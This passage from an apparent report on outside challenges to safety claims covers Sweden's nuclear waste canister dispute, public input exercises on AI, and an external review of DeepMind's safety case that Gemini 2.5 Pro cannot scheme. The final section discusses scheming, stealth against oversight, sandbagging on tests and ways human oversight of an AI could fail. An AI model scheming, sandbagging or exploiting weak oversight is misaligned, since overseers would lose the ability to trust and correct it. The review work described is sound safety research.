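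The 17% limit also had a weakness that the hearing largely missed. Cladding can absorb hydrogen during long use, or near the place where it bursts in an accident. Hache and Chung report that cladding with more than about 700 parts per million of hydrogen can become brittle even when oxidation is below 17%. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems (ECCS) Cladding Acceptance Criteria* later proposed new limits because researchers had discovered new ways that cladding becomes brittle. More cross-examination in 1972 would probably not have revealed the hydrogen problem, because laboratories in Illinois and Japan did not publish the main experiments until the early 1980s.

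## The Swedish nuclear waste repository and the copper canister

The American groups that disputed emergency cooling had no public money, and the agency they were challenging made the final decision. Critics of Sweden's planned nuclear waste repository could take their objections to both an environmental court and the radiation regulator, and for years they received public funding to do so. In January 2018, the court and the regulator gave the government different answers about the same safety case.

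### Copper, clay and rock

Sweden's nuclear power companies jointly formed SKB, the Swedish Nuclear Fuel and Waste Management Company, to deal with their waste. In March 2011 SKB applied to bury about 12,000 tonnes of it, mostly spent reactor fuel, at Forsmark on the Baltic coast. Its method, KBS-3, relies on three barriers:

- Canister: about 6,000 canisters would hold roughly two tonnes of waste each. Each has a cast-iron insert inside a copper shell 50 mm thick.
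- Clay: a layer of bentonite, the mineral from the Cumbrian trial, would surround each canister. It swells when wet and would slow the spread of any leak.
- Rock: the canisters would lie about 470 metres down, in bedrock with few fractures.

Building, filling and sealing the repository would take about 70 years. In a safety analysis of some 900 pages covering the first million years after closure, SKB concludes that the risk to people would stay well below the regulator's limit. Nacka District Court's *Statement of the Land and Environment Court* (2018) describes the canister as the repository's primary safety feature, since nothing can leak while the copper and iron remain intact.

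### Copper in water without oxygen

Copper corrodes when oxygen is present, but little oxygen remains in a sealed repository. Standard chemistry predicts that copper barely reacts with pure water once the dissolved oxygen has gone. Some scientists disputed this after running their own experiments, in which they looked for the hydrogen gas that copper would release if it corroded by taking oxygen from water molecules. They reported hydrogen pressures above the background level and concluded that the copper was corroding.

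The campaigners also cited field tests. The Swedish NGO Office for Nuclear Waste Review (MKG), an alliance of environmental groups, set out its view in its *Translation into English of the Swedish Environmental Court's opinion*. In the FEBEX experiment in Switzerland, copper developed pits during 18 years in clay. SKB blamed oxygen that had leaked in. MKG replied that such experiments run out of oxygen within weeks or months, so a leak could not explain the damage. In Sweden, SKB dug up a test package in 2006 after five years of heating, and the copper showed "unexpectedly high corrosion". MKG wanted SKB to retrieve the remaining packages, which by 2018 had been underground for much longer.

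### A court beside the regulator

A Swedish repository needs approval under two laws. SKB applied under the Environmental Code to the Land and Environment Court, part of Nacka District Court, and under the Nuclear Activities Act to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM). Both bodies examined the application and advised the government, which made the decision under each law. According to the Supreme Administrative Court (2023), lawmakers wanted people accountable to voters to make such decisions. The local council must normally agree before the government can approve a repository under the Environmental Code.

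The court took written submissions and then held hearings in autumn 2017, in Nacka and in the two municipalities where SKB wanted to build. Two judges, two technical councillors and two special members took part in its statement. They considered testimony from both SKB and its critics, so experts who disagreed had to make their case on the same record, as experts in the American cooling hearing had done under cross-examination.

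SKB had the burden of proof. The court accepted that nobody could fully investigate leaks 100,000 years ahead, and it would tolerate uncertainties that were small in total. But it gave no credit for research that SKB planned to do after approval. The regulator, by contrast, reviews a nuclear facility in steps and expects more detailed evidence at each one, so it could recommend approval while some questions remained open.

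### Public money for the critics

Few campaign groups have the money to work through a 900-page safety analysis and its supporting studies. From 2005, groups could apply for money from Sweden's nuclear waste fund, which reactor owners finance through a fee on the electricity they produce. The government wanted the groups to be able to hire experts they trusted, and it hoped that well-founded questions from the groups would improve SKB's investigation.

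Miljödepartementet's *Långsiktig finansiering av kommuners och ideella föreningars medverkan i frågor om slutförvar* (2022), a memorandum from the environment ministry, sets out the rules:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Maximum per group | SEK 2.5 million a year |
| Maximum for all groups | SEK 3.5 million a year |
| Who could apply | Democratically run non-profit associations with at least 1,000 members, alone or as an alliance, that took part in the official consultation |
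| What the money could pay for | Salaries, offices and administration for consulting with SKB, commenting on its application and following the issue |
| What it could not pay for | Information aimed at the general public, beyond the consultation itself |
| When it ended | Twelve months after the formal announcement of the application |

The overall maximum had started at SEK 3 million, very roughly $400,000. Even the later figure is less than 0.1 per cent of the SEK 4,053 million that Kärnavfallsfonden, the agency that manages the fund, reports paying out in 2024. MKG used its share to run an office in Gothenburg with two or three employees.

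Sweden's Council on Legislation, which scrutinises draft laws, objected to supporting campaign groups from a fee meant to cover an industry's specific costs, because taxes should normally pay for such support. The government answered that reactor owners already had a duty to have the disposal question examined from all sides. In 2008, the state's public management agency found that the money had led to active participation and better consultations, although the records did not always show whether groups had spent it as intended. That evaluation came nine years before the court hearing, so it is not evidence of whether the funding affected the decision.

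The time limit on the funding caused more trouble than the amount. In a letter to the ministry, MKG (2010) warned that the regulator would need two or three years to review the application, so the money could run out before the court considered long-term safety. SKB had also declined to share its main safety analysis during the consultation, saying that people could comment on it after SKB had applied. The groups therefore had years of funding before they could read that analysis, but could count on only one more year of funding after the court announced the application.

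The waste fund stopped supporting the groups in 2017, the year of the hearing. The government had considered extending the support but feared that this would in effect make the industry pay its opponents' legal costs, which the groups had no right to recover from an applicant. MKG disagreed because it thought the money no longer belonged to the industry once it was in the fund. The government instead provided up to SEK 2.5 million from the state budget for 2017, and about SEK 3 million a year after that.

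The replacement funding was easier to withdraw. In July 2022 the ministry proposed funding the groups from the waste fund again, lowering the membership requirement to 100 and continuing support until the repository was in routine operation. A new government took office that autumn and dropped the groups from the plan. MKG closed its office at the end of 2023, lost its last employee and continued with volunteers.

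### Two answers on one day

On 23 January 2018, the regulator recommended approval. The court, in a unanimous statement issued the same day, approved of the site, the rock, the clay and the environmental impact assessment, but not the evidence on the canister. It told the government that the repository was permissible only if SKB documented its long-term safety despite five uncertainties:

- corrosion in oxygen-free water;
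- pitting, in which sulphide in the groundwater eats small holes in the copper;
- stress corrosion, in which sulphide and mechanical strain together cause cracks;
- hydrogen embrittlement, in which hydrogen enters the metal and weakens it;
- the effect of radiation from the fuel on pitting, cracking and embrittlement.

The court also asked whether a "sauna effect" might make the pitting and cracking worse. Heat from the fuel would evaporate water near the canister, and the salts left behind might build up on the copper.

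SKB's analysis had left out most of these uncertainties, and the court thought them too serious to conclude that the repository met the regulator's risk limit. It wanted further investigation of the canister, followed by a new calculation that included any remaining uncertainties, but it did not prescribe particular experiments. Its other main condition was that someone settle who would be legally responsible for the repository hundreds or thousands of years after closure.

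SKB's managing director, Eva Halldén, conceded in SKB's *The Land and Environment Court’s statement in the environmental licensing process* that the company had not fully answered the court's questions about the canister. She added that the regulator believed SKB had the potential to meet the legal requirements. That wording helps explain how the regulator and the court could disagree, since the regulator asked whether SKB was likely to be able to show that the repository was safe, and the court asked whether it had already shown this.

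MKG gives two further reasons. It says the court drew on many scientific sources while the regulator relied on SKB's material, and that the regulator's main corrosion expert had not wanted to approve the application at that stage. The court's statement confirms that it weighed the opponents' evidence against SKB's analysis. The claim about the corrosion expert comes from a party to the dispute, but if it is right, the regulator's single recommendation hid a disagreement among its staff.

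### The new evidence and its reviewers

SKB submitted a supplementary report on the canister in 2019. It had been studying these forms of damage for years but now did more analysis and testing. The regulator commissioned outside reviews, which it published that November. One of them, *SSM's external experts' reviews of SKB's report on supplementary information* (Scully, Hicks and colleagues, 2019), examined SKB's answers to the court.

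The reviewers largely rejected the critics' best-known claim. Nobody had reproduced the high hydrogen pressures the critics reported. In later experiments, researchers connected copper cells to sensitive detectors and found no hydrogen above background levels, although oxygen leaks had spoiled some tests and many readings were close to the detection limit. Chemical calculations did not support the existence of the copper compound that such high pressures would require. The reviewers accepted 1 mm of corrosion in a million years as a pessimistic upper bound. At that rate, a canister would lose 0.1 mm of its 50 mm of copper in 100,000 years. They considered the question exhausted and thought sulphide was a much more plausible threat.

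On some of the other questions they were less satisfied:

| Possible damage | SKB's answer | Scully and colleagues' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Sauna effect | Vapour would condense in the nearby clay, so little salt could build up | Reasonable, but SKB should explain the salt found near the heater in FEBEX and confirm that sulphide would not build up either |
| Pitting | The dense surface film that pitting requires would not form | Probably right about the film, but shallow pitting remained poorly explained |
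| Stress corrosion | Cracks appeared only when sulphide reached the copper about 10,000 times faster than expected in the repository | Unlikely, but SKB had not ruled out very slow cracking |
| Hydrogen embrittlement | Hydrogen would not penetrate deeply into the copper | Deep penetration might not be necessary, and the tests were too short |

The doubts about cracking came from the way researchers had tested the copper. They had slowly stretched a sample in a corrosive solution until it broke. A sample breaks long before a crack that takes decades or centuries to grow could become visible, so the method can miss the slow cracking that matters in a repository. Scully and colleagues recommended long experiments on copper that already had a crack in it. Several of the earlier tests exposed samples to much harsher conditions than a canister would face, which counts in SKB's favour but does not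 make up for the tests being too short.

### Approval with objections still open

On 27 January 2022, the government approved the repository under both laws. It found that SKB had satisfactorily supplied the information the court had asked for. The Swedish Society for Nature Conservation and MKG disagreed and called the decision "regrettable and irresponsible", according to CND Salisbury's *Sweden, go-ahead for Dump* (2022).

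The government also required SKB to get the regulator's approval for a safety report before construction, before trial operation and before routine operation. These conditions make it possible to deal with the cracking question later. The campaigners probably had little influence on them, because Sweden had used the same stepwise review for all its nuclear power plants.

Six environmental organisations asked the Supreme Administrative Court to overturn the approval, arguing that the law required sufficient knowledge before a permit was granted. The court ruled against them in May 2023. It was reviewing whether the decision was lawful, and it found that the relevant rules leave the government considerable room for judgement. It also noted that there was no practical alternative to KBS-3. The campaigners had long wanted SKB to pursue disposal in very deep boreholes, but nobody had developed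 that method far enough to compare it with KBS-3.

The Supreme Administrative Court noted that investigations could continue for about 50 years while the repository was receiving canisters. The environmental court had refused to count future research of this kind. Studying the copper for as long as possible is sensible, but a problem discovered after 30 years would be much harder to fix because thousands of canisters would already be underground.

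After the government approved the repository in 2022, the case returned to the environmental court. In October 2024 the court issued the permit and allowed preparatory work to begin even if someone appealed. The permit covers waste from the 12 reactors in Sweden's existing programme but not from future reactors, according to AFP's *Swedish court grants permit to build nuclear waste burial site* (2024). MKG, which by then had no staff, appealed over copper corrosion. All Things Nordic's *Nuclear waste repository in Sweden second only to Finland* (2025) reported that work was continuing during the appeal.

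Construction has been under way since 2025, according to a report by members of a British government advisory committee who visited in September 2026, reproduced in nuclear-news' *UK’s Committee on Radioactive Waste Managemen (CoRWM) visit to Sweden’s radioactive waste* (2026). The first work was above ground because SKB needed the regulator to approve a safety report before tunnelling. SKB expected the repository to be ready for commissioning in the mid-2030s. It must also submit a research programme every three years, which includes work on the canister. MKG sent the regulator comments on the latest programme in December 2025, and the government approved the programme in June 2026, according to Regeringskansliet's *Regeringen godkänner fortsatt program för slutförvar* (2026).

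### A gap in the evidence or a needless delay

The challenge reached level 2 on the scale of effects because SKB had to extend its safety argument to cover damage that its first analysis had largely left out. New test results alone would have counted as level 1. The evidence of cause is unusually good because the Supreme Administrative Court, which ruled against the campaigners, found that scientific objections to the canister had led to renewed analyses. MKG shares the credit with independent scientists in *The Swedish Environmental Court’s no to the final repository*, and their contributions would be hard to separate. The court also noted that the new analyses did not change the underlying conclusions about safety. SKB still plans to use the same copper, clay and rock.

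There was probably some delay, which would count as level 3. Four years passed between the court's statement and the government's decision, and SKB and the reviewers needed part of that time for the canister. But more than two of those years came after the reviews, and there is no record of when the government would otherwise have decided. The court did not hold up the earlier stage, because the regulator took just as long to reach its own recommendation.

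People who think the court delayed a sound project can cite the regulator's support, a favourable international review of long-term safety in 2012, and the failure to reproduce the hydrogen measurements. According to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026), Finland has since licensed a repository of the same basic design, the first in the world for used fuel to receive an operating licence. This is a reason for some confidence, but it is not an independent test of the copper, because both projects rely on the same kind of canister. While Sweden waited, the spent fuel stayed in an interim store at Oskarshamn, where in 2021 the government allowed SKB to keep more of it.

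The evidence supports the other reading, that the court found a real gap. SKB's director admitted that the company had not fully answered the questions, and the regulator's reviewers later found that its tests could not detect very slow cracking. These findings don't show that the canisters will fail. The critics appear to have been wrong about copper in oxygen-free water, or at least unable to prove their point, but their challenge led the court to examine other kinds of damage for which SKB's evidence was weaker. The government then approved the repository before anyone had completely closed the gap.

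Environmental courts may lose the ability to make such a request, because an official inquiry seeking more efficient licensing has proposed that they stop examining nuclear safety and radiation protection. The environmental appeal court had no objection in principle (Mark- och miljööverdomstolen, *Remiss av delbetänkandet Ny kärnkraft i Sverige*, 2025). Nacka tingsrätt (2025), which handled the repository case, replied that it had not had to duplicate work unnecessarily and that the case took so long because the project was complex and largely unique. If the proposed rule had applied in 2018, the request for more evidence on the canister would have had to come from the regulator or the government, and the regulator had already recommended approval.

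## Public input, public testing and citizens' assemblies on AI

The Swedish campaigners disputed a particular safety claim, and a court compared their evidence with the company's. Organisers of public exercises on AI have mostly asked people about other things. Developers have asked people how a chatbot should answer awkward questions, or invited them to look for its mistakes. A county in Washington State asked residents how local officials should use AI. None of these organisers showed people a developer's safety case and asked whether it justified releasing the model.

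Some of these exercises still had an effect. Deciding what a model should say is different from choosing a testing threshold, a safeguard or a release date, so each exercise needs separate scores on the scale of effects for model behaviour and for safety decisions.

### A public constitution for Claude

In 2023 Anthropic trained its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles compiled by its employees. During training, another model compared two answers to a question and picked the one that better fitted a given principle, and Claude learned from those choices. This made it fairly easy to test what would happen if somebody else wrote the list.

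Anthropic gathered public input with the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco research organisation. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team recruited 1,002 American adults who reflected the population in age, gender, income and region. The team screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because participants in an unscreened pilot had submitted confused or irrelevant statements. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own.

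The organisers decided which statements to include. The Collective Intelligence Project moderated them under criteria set in advance and kept 275. It removed duplicates, nonsense and abuse, but also ideas that a constitution could not put into effect. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the company's web post on the exercise, gives the example of a statement that people with criminal records should have restricted access to AI. That may be a poor idea, but the criteria excluded it even though who can use a model is a real question about safeguards.

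Polis had sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns. For each remaining statement, the researchers estimated the probability that a random member of each group would agree, and multiplied the two probabilities. A statement with 90% agreement in both groups scored 0.81, while one with 99% in one group and 50% in the other scored about 0.5. The researchers worked down from the highest score until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off score at 0.723.

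This method stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also discards the statements that divide the public most. It excluded both a statement that AI should put the common good before individual rights and one that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare.

About half of the concepts and values in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public one put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The researchers trained two small models in the same way, one on each constitution. The two did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and users found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less stereotype bias in all nine social categories tested, including disability. Anthropic thought it had probably been a mistake to train both models on the same questions, because some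 of the public's principles may have had no relevant questions. The experiment may therefore understate the difference public input could make.

Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) states that the company responded to the exercise by adding one principle, that Claude should be understanding of, and accessible to, people with disabilities. The evidence of cause is unusually clear because the company credits the public for the change. The exercise therefore scores 2 for model behaviour, but 0 for safety decisions, which it did not cover.

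In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a much longer constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names Anthropic employees and several Claude models among its authors, and thanks external reviewers. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri objects that the document does not mention the public exercise. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), he argues that Anthropic has been open about its reasoning, but that openness does not give the company democratic authority over the people its models affect.

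The disability principle went into Claude 3, so Abiri goes too far when he writes that Anthropic's product arm ignored the experiment. He is also generous in calling the public constitution "democratically formed", given how heavily the organisers selected and rewrote its contents. But he is right that Anthropic held the power, since the participants could not make it adopt any of their principles or keep the one it had adopted.

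### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In 2025 the company asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries for their views, and its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the results. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 invented chatbot requests and explained their preferences, but did not read the Model Spec.

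OpenAI then checked whether people's preferences matched its rules by giving the Model Spec to one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, and telling it to rank the same answers. The participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support than it looks. It measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the rules, and OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation. OpenAI also chose the requests. People who agree about individual answers may still object to a general rule.

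A researcher and a reasoning model each drafted possible changes based on the disagreements. OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept, taking into account the company's safety policy, its product plans and risks that the survey could not reveal. OpenAI did not go back to the participants to check that the final proposals reflected what they had meant. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), which both summarise the company's announcement, give three outcomes:

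| Subject | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive political content for a broad audience | Adopted clearer wording, which allows it whatever the topic, politician or party | The old wording was ambiguous |
| More closely tailored political content | Rejected, although many participants favoured it | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred, although a large share of participants supported it | Safeguards needed more research and product work |

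OpenAI's refusal to allow more tailored political content is easy to defend. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and a message that seems harmless on its own could be dangerous if a campaign sent millions of them, each written for its recipient. OpenAI was more cautious than the participants, and it published its reason. That is more than the Cumbrian farmers got from the ministry, though OpenAI could have chosen not to reply.

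The survey reaches level 2 for model behaviour, because OpenAI credits it with a change to the rules. It belongs near the bottom of that level if the new political wording is typical, because that wording mainly clarified the old rule. It scores 0 for safety decisions. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts of the Model Spec behind the invented requests, including fairness, empathy, expressing uncertainty, avoiding factual errors and not producing erotica or gore. All of them concern how a model should answer, not whether OpenAI had shown that a model was safe enough to release. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* nevertheless presents this kind of consultation as a way "to help keep humanity in control of how AI is used".

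Hitzig and colleagues also tested how well the participants' stated wishes predicted which answers people would prefer. They turned the wishes into a scoring system and had 982 people, some of them new to the project, rank new answers. People preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The stated wishes therefore help predict preferences, but a company that followed them closely would still often produce answers that individual people liked less.

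OpenAI had earlier paid for outside experiments in collective decision-making through a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the experiments ran into frequent shifts in public opinion, bias in the choice of participants and difficulty combining views on polarising subjects. The survey concludes that major developers have explored public governance of model behaviour but do not seem to have adopted it in any meaningful way. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) similarly complains that projects that collect people's preferences to train models give participants no power over the resulting model.

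### The public as testers

Developers have also asked outsiders to find flaws in their models through red-teaming, which in AI means trying to make a model produce harmful or mistaken output. In May 2023 the White House announced that leading developers would open their models to public red-teaming at DEF CON, an annual computer security conference. More than 2,000 people took part that August.

Other organisers changed who did the testing and what they looked for:

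- Adversarial Nibbler, launched in July 2023, collected examples from the public of image generators producing unsafe pictures.
- The AI Democracy Project, in January 2024, had experts put questions about elections to five leading models. They rated about half of the answers inaccurate.
- An event in Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, in February 2024 combined testing with discussion of how AI might be useful in Black communities.

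There is a good argument for opening this work to people without technical training. A security specialist may not recognise an insult in a language they do not speak, or know that an answer about voting is wrong in one state. The Tamil speaker in the invented safety case could have found the filter's weakness just by trying the model. Social media companies had already learned, from relying on users to report abusive posts, that harm often depends on a context their staff do not know.

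A tester has a different role from a citizen with a say over a technology. A developer can turn a tester's discovery into a number, such as how often the model breaks a rule, or into an example for further training. This improves the product but gives the tester no influence over how many failures are acceptable or whether the company should release the model before fixing them. Public discussion of those questions is a form of oversight, but a testing event can take place without it.

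The testers' findings also had no set role in a safety argument. Suppose 200 people find failures in a weekend. A developer could treat that as a reason to delay, or as proof that the testing works and that it can now repair the model. Readers can tell which reaction is justified only if the developer said beforehand which claim the exercise tests and what result would count against it.

DEF CON's organisers and the AI Democracy Project both published results, so both reach level 1 for model behaviour. Either would reach level 2 if a developer stated that a particular finding had changed its model. Both remain at 0 for safety decisions unless evidence shows that a finding altered a threshold, a safeguard or a release.

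### A county assembly on local government's use of AI

In 2025 the radio station KNKX and the broadcaster Cascade PBS reported that local officials in Washington State were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. Nate Nehring, a member of the Snohomish County Council, read the reports and sponsored a resolution in support of a civic assembly, or citizens' panel. The assembly met over three weekends in spring 2026. According to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), the organisers sent thousands of letters, chose a representative group from those who replied and paid each member $500.

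Sources differ on the size of the Snohomish County assembly. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* and National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* give 40 members, but Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* and KNKX give 29. The smaller number fits the final voting better, because one proposal received 79%, which is not possible with 40 votes.

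The members heard from academics, AI company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway, then studied a list of the AI tools the county already used. Some were annoyed that it was so long. One tool helps emergency operators decide what to ask a caller, and several members worried that it might eventually replace the operators.

The assembly came closest to judging safety when it discussed mistakes. One group proposed that the county stop using any AI system if an audit found an error rate above 15%, while others thought the limit should be nearer 5%. Acceptable risk is difficult to set with a single number, because a tool that gets one email in 20 wrong is a nuisance, but one that misjudges one heart attack in 20 could lead to deaths. The oversight board that the assembly proposed would help with this, because members wanted it to classify each system by risk and decide how to audit it.

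A recommendation needed 80% support, and 35 passed. They included:

- Staff should disclose when they use AI to reply to residents.
- Humans should always make the final decision.
- Residents should have legal recourse if their data leaks.
- An oversight board should include independent experts, residents and county employees.

A proposal that the county should use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace whole departments or types of job, got 79% of the vote. If all 29 members voted, it failed by one vote.

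Even people who had enjoyed the assembly had mixed reactions. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, said the facilitators had been "very dismissive" of concerns about the environmental effects of data centres. Jillian Youngblood, whose organisation Civic Genius ran the assembly, replied that they had to concentrate on what the county controls directly. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to add them as an appendix. The citizens NASA consulted had faced a similar limit when the agency asked them how to capture an asteroid but not whether to do it.

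No county employees spoke to the assembly. The county executive's office said it had kept them away to protect the assembly's independence. Nehring would have liked them to attend, and some members wondered why they could not hear from the people whose work they were writing rules for. The decision had a practical drawback, since those employees could have said which recommendations would be hard to carry out.

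Council members said they would take the recommendations seriously and consider making them law. The assembly was due to present its report on 8 July. When New America announced a public discussion for 2 November with Nehring and his colleague Jared Mead, it mentioned no recommendation that the county had adopted. The assembly therefore scores 0 on both counts for now. It could easily reach level 2 or 3 if the council limits or stops the use of a particular tool and credits the assembly. Even then, the change would affect how one county uses AI, and the companies that make the tools would still judge the tools' safety themselves.

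### A global assembly to set the pace

The most ambitious proposal would give citizens a say in how fast frontier AI develops. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower progress, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. Eleven days later, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) argued that such statements would not be enough. Hélène Landemore is a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs.

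They argue that each company fears its rivals will carry on if it slows down, and that the American and Chinese governments have the same fear about each other. They compare this to a "stag hunt", a problem in game theory named after a story of Rousseau's. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but it escapes if any of them leaves to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal. Every hunter would prefer the stag, but one who doubts that the others will stay will go after the hare.

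A company's willingness to slow down depends on how much it trusts its rivals to do the same. As an invented example, suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of two companies, racing ahead is worth 6 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A company gains by slowing down only if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do the same. If five rivals must all slow down, and each decides independently, the company needs about 90% confidence in each, since 0.9 to the fifth power is roughly 0.6.

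Landemore and Tang conclude that the companies and governments need assurance more than coercion. They want outside experts to verify what each company is doing, and a witness that every side finds credible. Evaluators whom the companies bring in, and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds, could not reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

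The argument depends on the hunters preferring the stag. If racing ahead while the others slow down were worth 12 instead of 6, a company would gain most by racing when it trusted its rivals to hold back, and no witness could change that. President Trump appears to see the contest this way. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI, wins". Landemore and Tang think a lead won by racing might ruin everyone, including the leader. The disagreement is therefore largely about how dangerous the technology is. An assembly might make people take the danger more seriously, but it could not establish how great the danger is.

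Independence could also leave the assembly without influence. The European comparison of citizens' panels found that those organised without a connection to a decision got little response. A global assembly that no government had commissioned would have the same problem, but if one government commissioned it, other governments might find it less credible. Landemore and Tang could reply that a witness needs trust, not legal power. That is plausible if the assembly only has to confirm that everyone has kept a promise, but someone with power over the companies has to make the promise first.

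An assembly would also depend on other people for its evidence. Its members could legitimately say how much risk humanity should accept in return for faster progress. But to decide how fast development should therefore go, they would need to know what the newest models can do and how well the safeguards work, and much of this information is confidential. Whoever chose their briefing material would have considerable influence over the answer, as NASA may have had in its forums. If the assembly deliberated for several months, its evidence could easily be out of date because companies had replaced the models it described.

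Opinion polls already show some support for a slowdown, at least in the United States. In the five national polls from 2026 that Hendrix compares, between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The pollsters worded their questions differently, and people who answered "too fast" did not specify which work should stop, for how long or with what tradeoffs. An assembly could work through those details, which is a better reason to hold one than finding out whether people are worried.

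The proposal has no score because nobody has carried it out. A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI is doing more modest preparatory work. It wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to become part of international AI governance, and its supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. In July 2026 it launched a white paper and sent recommendations for the next United Nations dialogue on AI governance. In September it held workshops online and in the United States to design a toolkit for communities to run their own assemblies.

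## Outside reviews of DeepMind's and Anthropic's safety arguments

Two groups of specialists have examined whether a developer had shown that its model was safe, which none of the public exercises on AI did. Six reviewers assessed a safety case by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, relying almost entirely on published documents. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, read confidential drafts of Anthropic's risk reports and questioned the company's staff.

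### DeepMind's case that Gemini could not scheme

In May 2025 DeepMind published a safety case on scheming for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. An AI schemes when it covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Proving that a model has no such aims is very hard, so DeepMind argued instead that the model could not scheme well enough to cause severe harm while the company's own staff were using it.

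The argument has two branches:

- What severe harm would take: a misaligned model would need both stealth (the ability to get around human oversight unnoticed) at the level of the most skilled people, and situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and of the setting it is running in).
- What the model lacks: Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have enough of at least one of these abilities.

The conclusion follows if both branches hold, because a model that lacks either ability cannot do something that requires both. DeepMind supported the first branch with published research and its own reasoning about threats, and the second by testing the model on tasks meant to stand in for real scheming.

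Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) describe their review of this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each worked about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. They knew about safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

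Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that nobody would just adopt a colleague's view. Two of them then checked the logic, each taking one branch of the argument before criticising the other's work. The team also made its own list of ways the model could cause harm and read the research DeepMind had cited. They tried to show that the system was not safe to use, to offset a developer's bias towards its own argument.

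The reviewers spent much of their time filling gaps in DeepMind's safety case. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make a decision about Gemini or had meant it as research, and they had to supply their own definition of severe harm. They also did not know whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind alone or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Gmail and Search. A misaligned model could do far more damage if deployed across Google. The reviewers write that with closer contact, they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing information.

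### Two accidents and three counter-cases

The reviewers' most concrete objection was to DeepMind's argument about stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be just as skilled to succeed. Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph supporting this claim and cited two accidents in response.

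In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases, one bad change to a system with far-reaching effects got past the normal checks without anyone at the company having to hide anything.

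CrowdStrike is the better counterexample, since Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers treated as severe. DeepMind could also answer that both were accidents, and that a saboteur has to get a harmful change past people who may be looking for one. But a model that understood the checks might deliberately cause a failure like CrowdStrike's. The accidents therefore remove much of the support for the claim that a scheming AI would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled people, although they don't show how much stealth it would need.

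To judge the test results, two reviewers asked whether DeepMind would have been more likely to get them if its claim were true than if it were false. They graded the evidence on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation:

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from DeepMind's tests |
|---|---|
| It does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
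| It lacks that level of stealth in real use | Weak |
| It does not reliably show the situationally aware behaviour that the tests measure | Moderate |
| It lacks basic situational awareness in real use | Weak |

DeepMind's conclusion depends on the claims about real use, which have weaker evidence. The reviewers gave no probabilities because these would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They admit that the grades were not directly useful and that the main benefit was having to look at the evidence from several angles.

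The team then wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion:

- Reliance on tests: DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), its tests covered a narrow range of tasks, and a model with extra tools or a longer memory might do better.
- Reliance on human oversight: DeepMind had not specified what the oversight consisted of. An AI works faster than an employee and can produce more than people can check, and those who check it may get tired or come to trust it too much.
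- Reliance on the finished product: DeepMind offered evidence about the model's behaviour but none about how the company had developed and managed it. Aviation and nuclear power require both.

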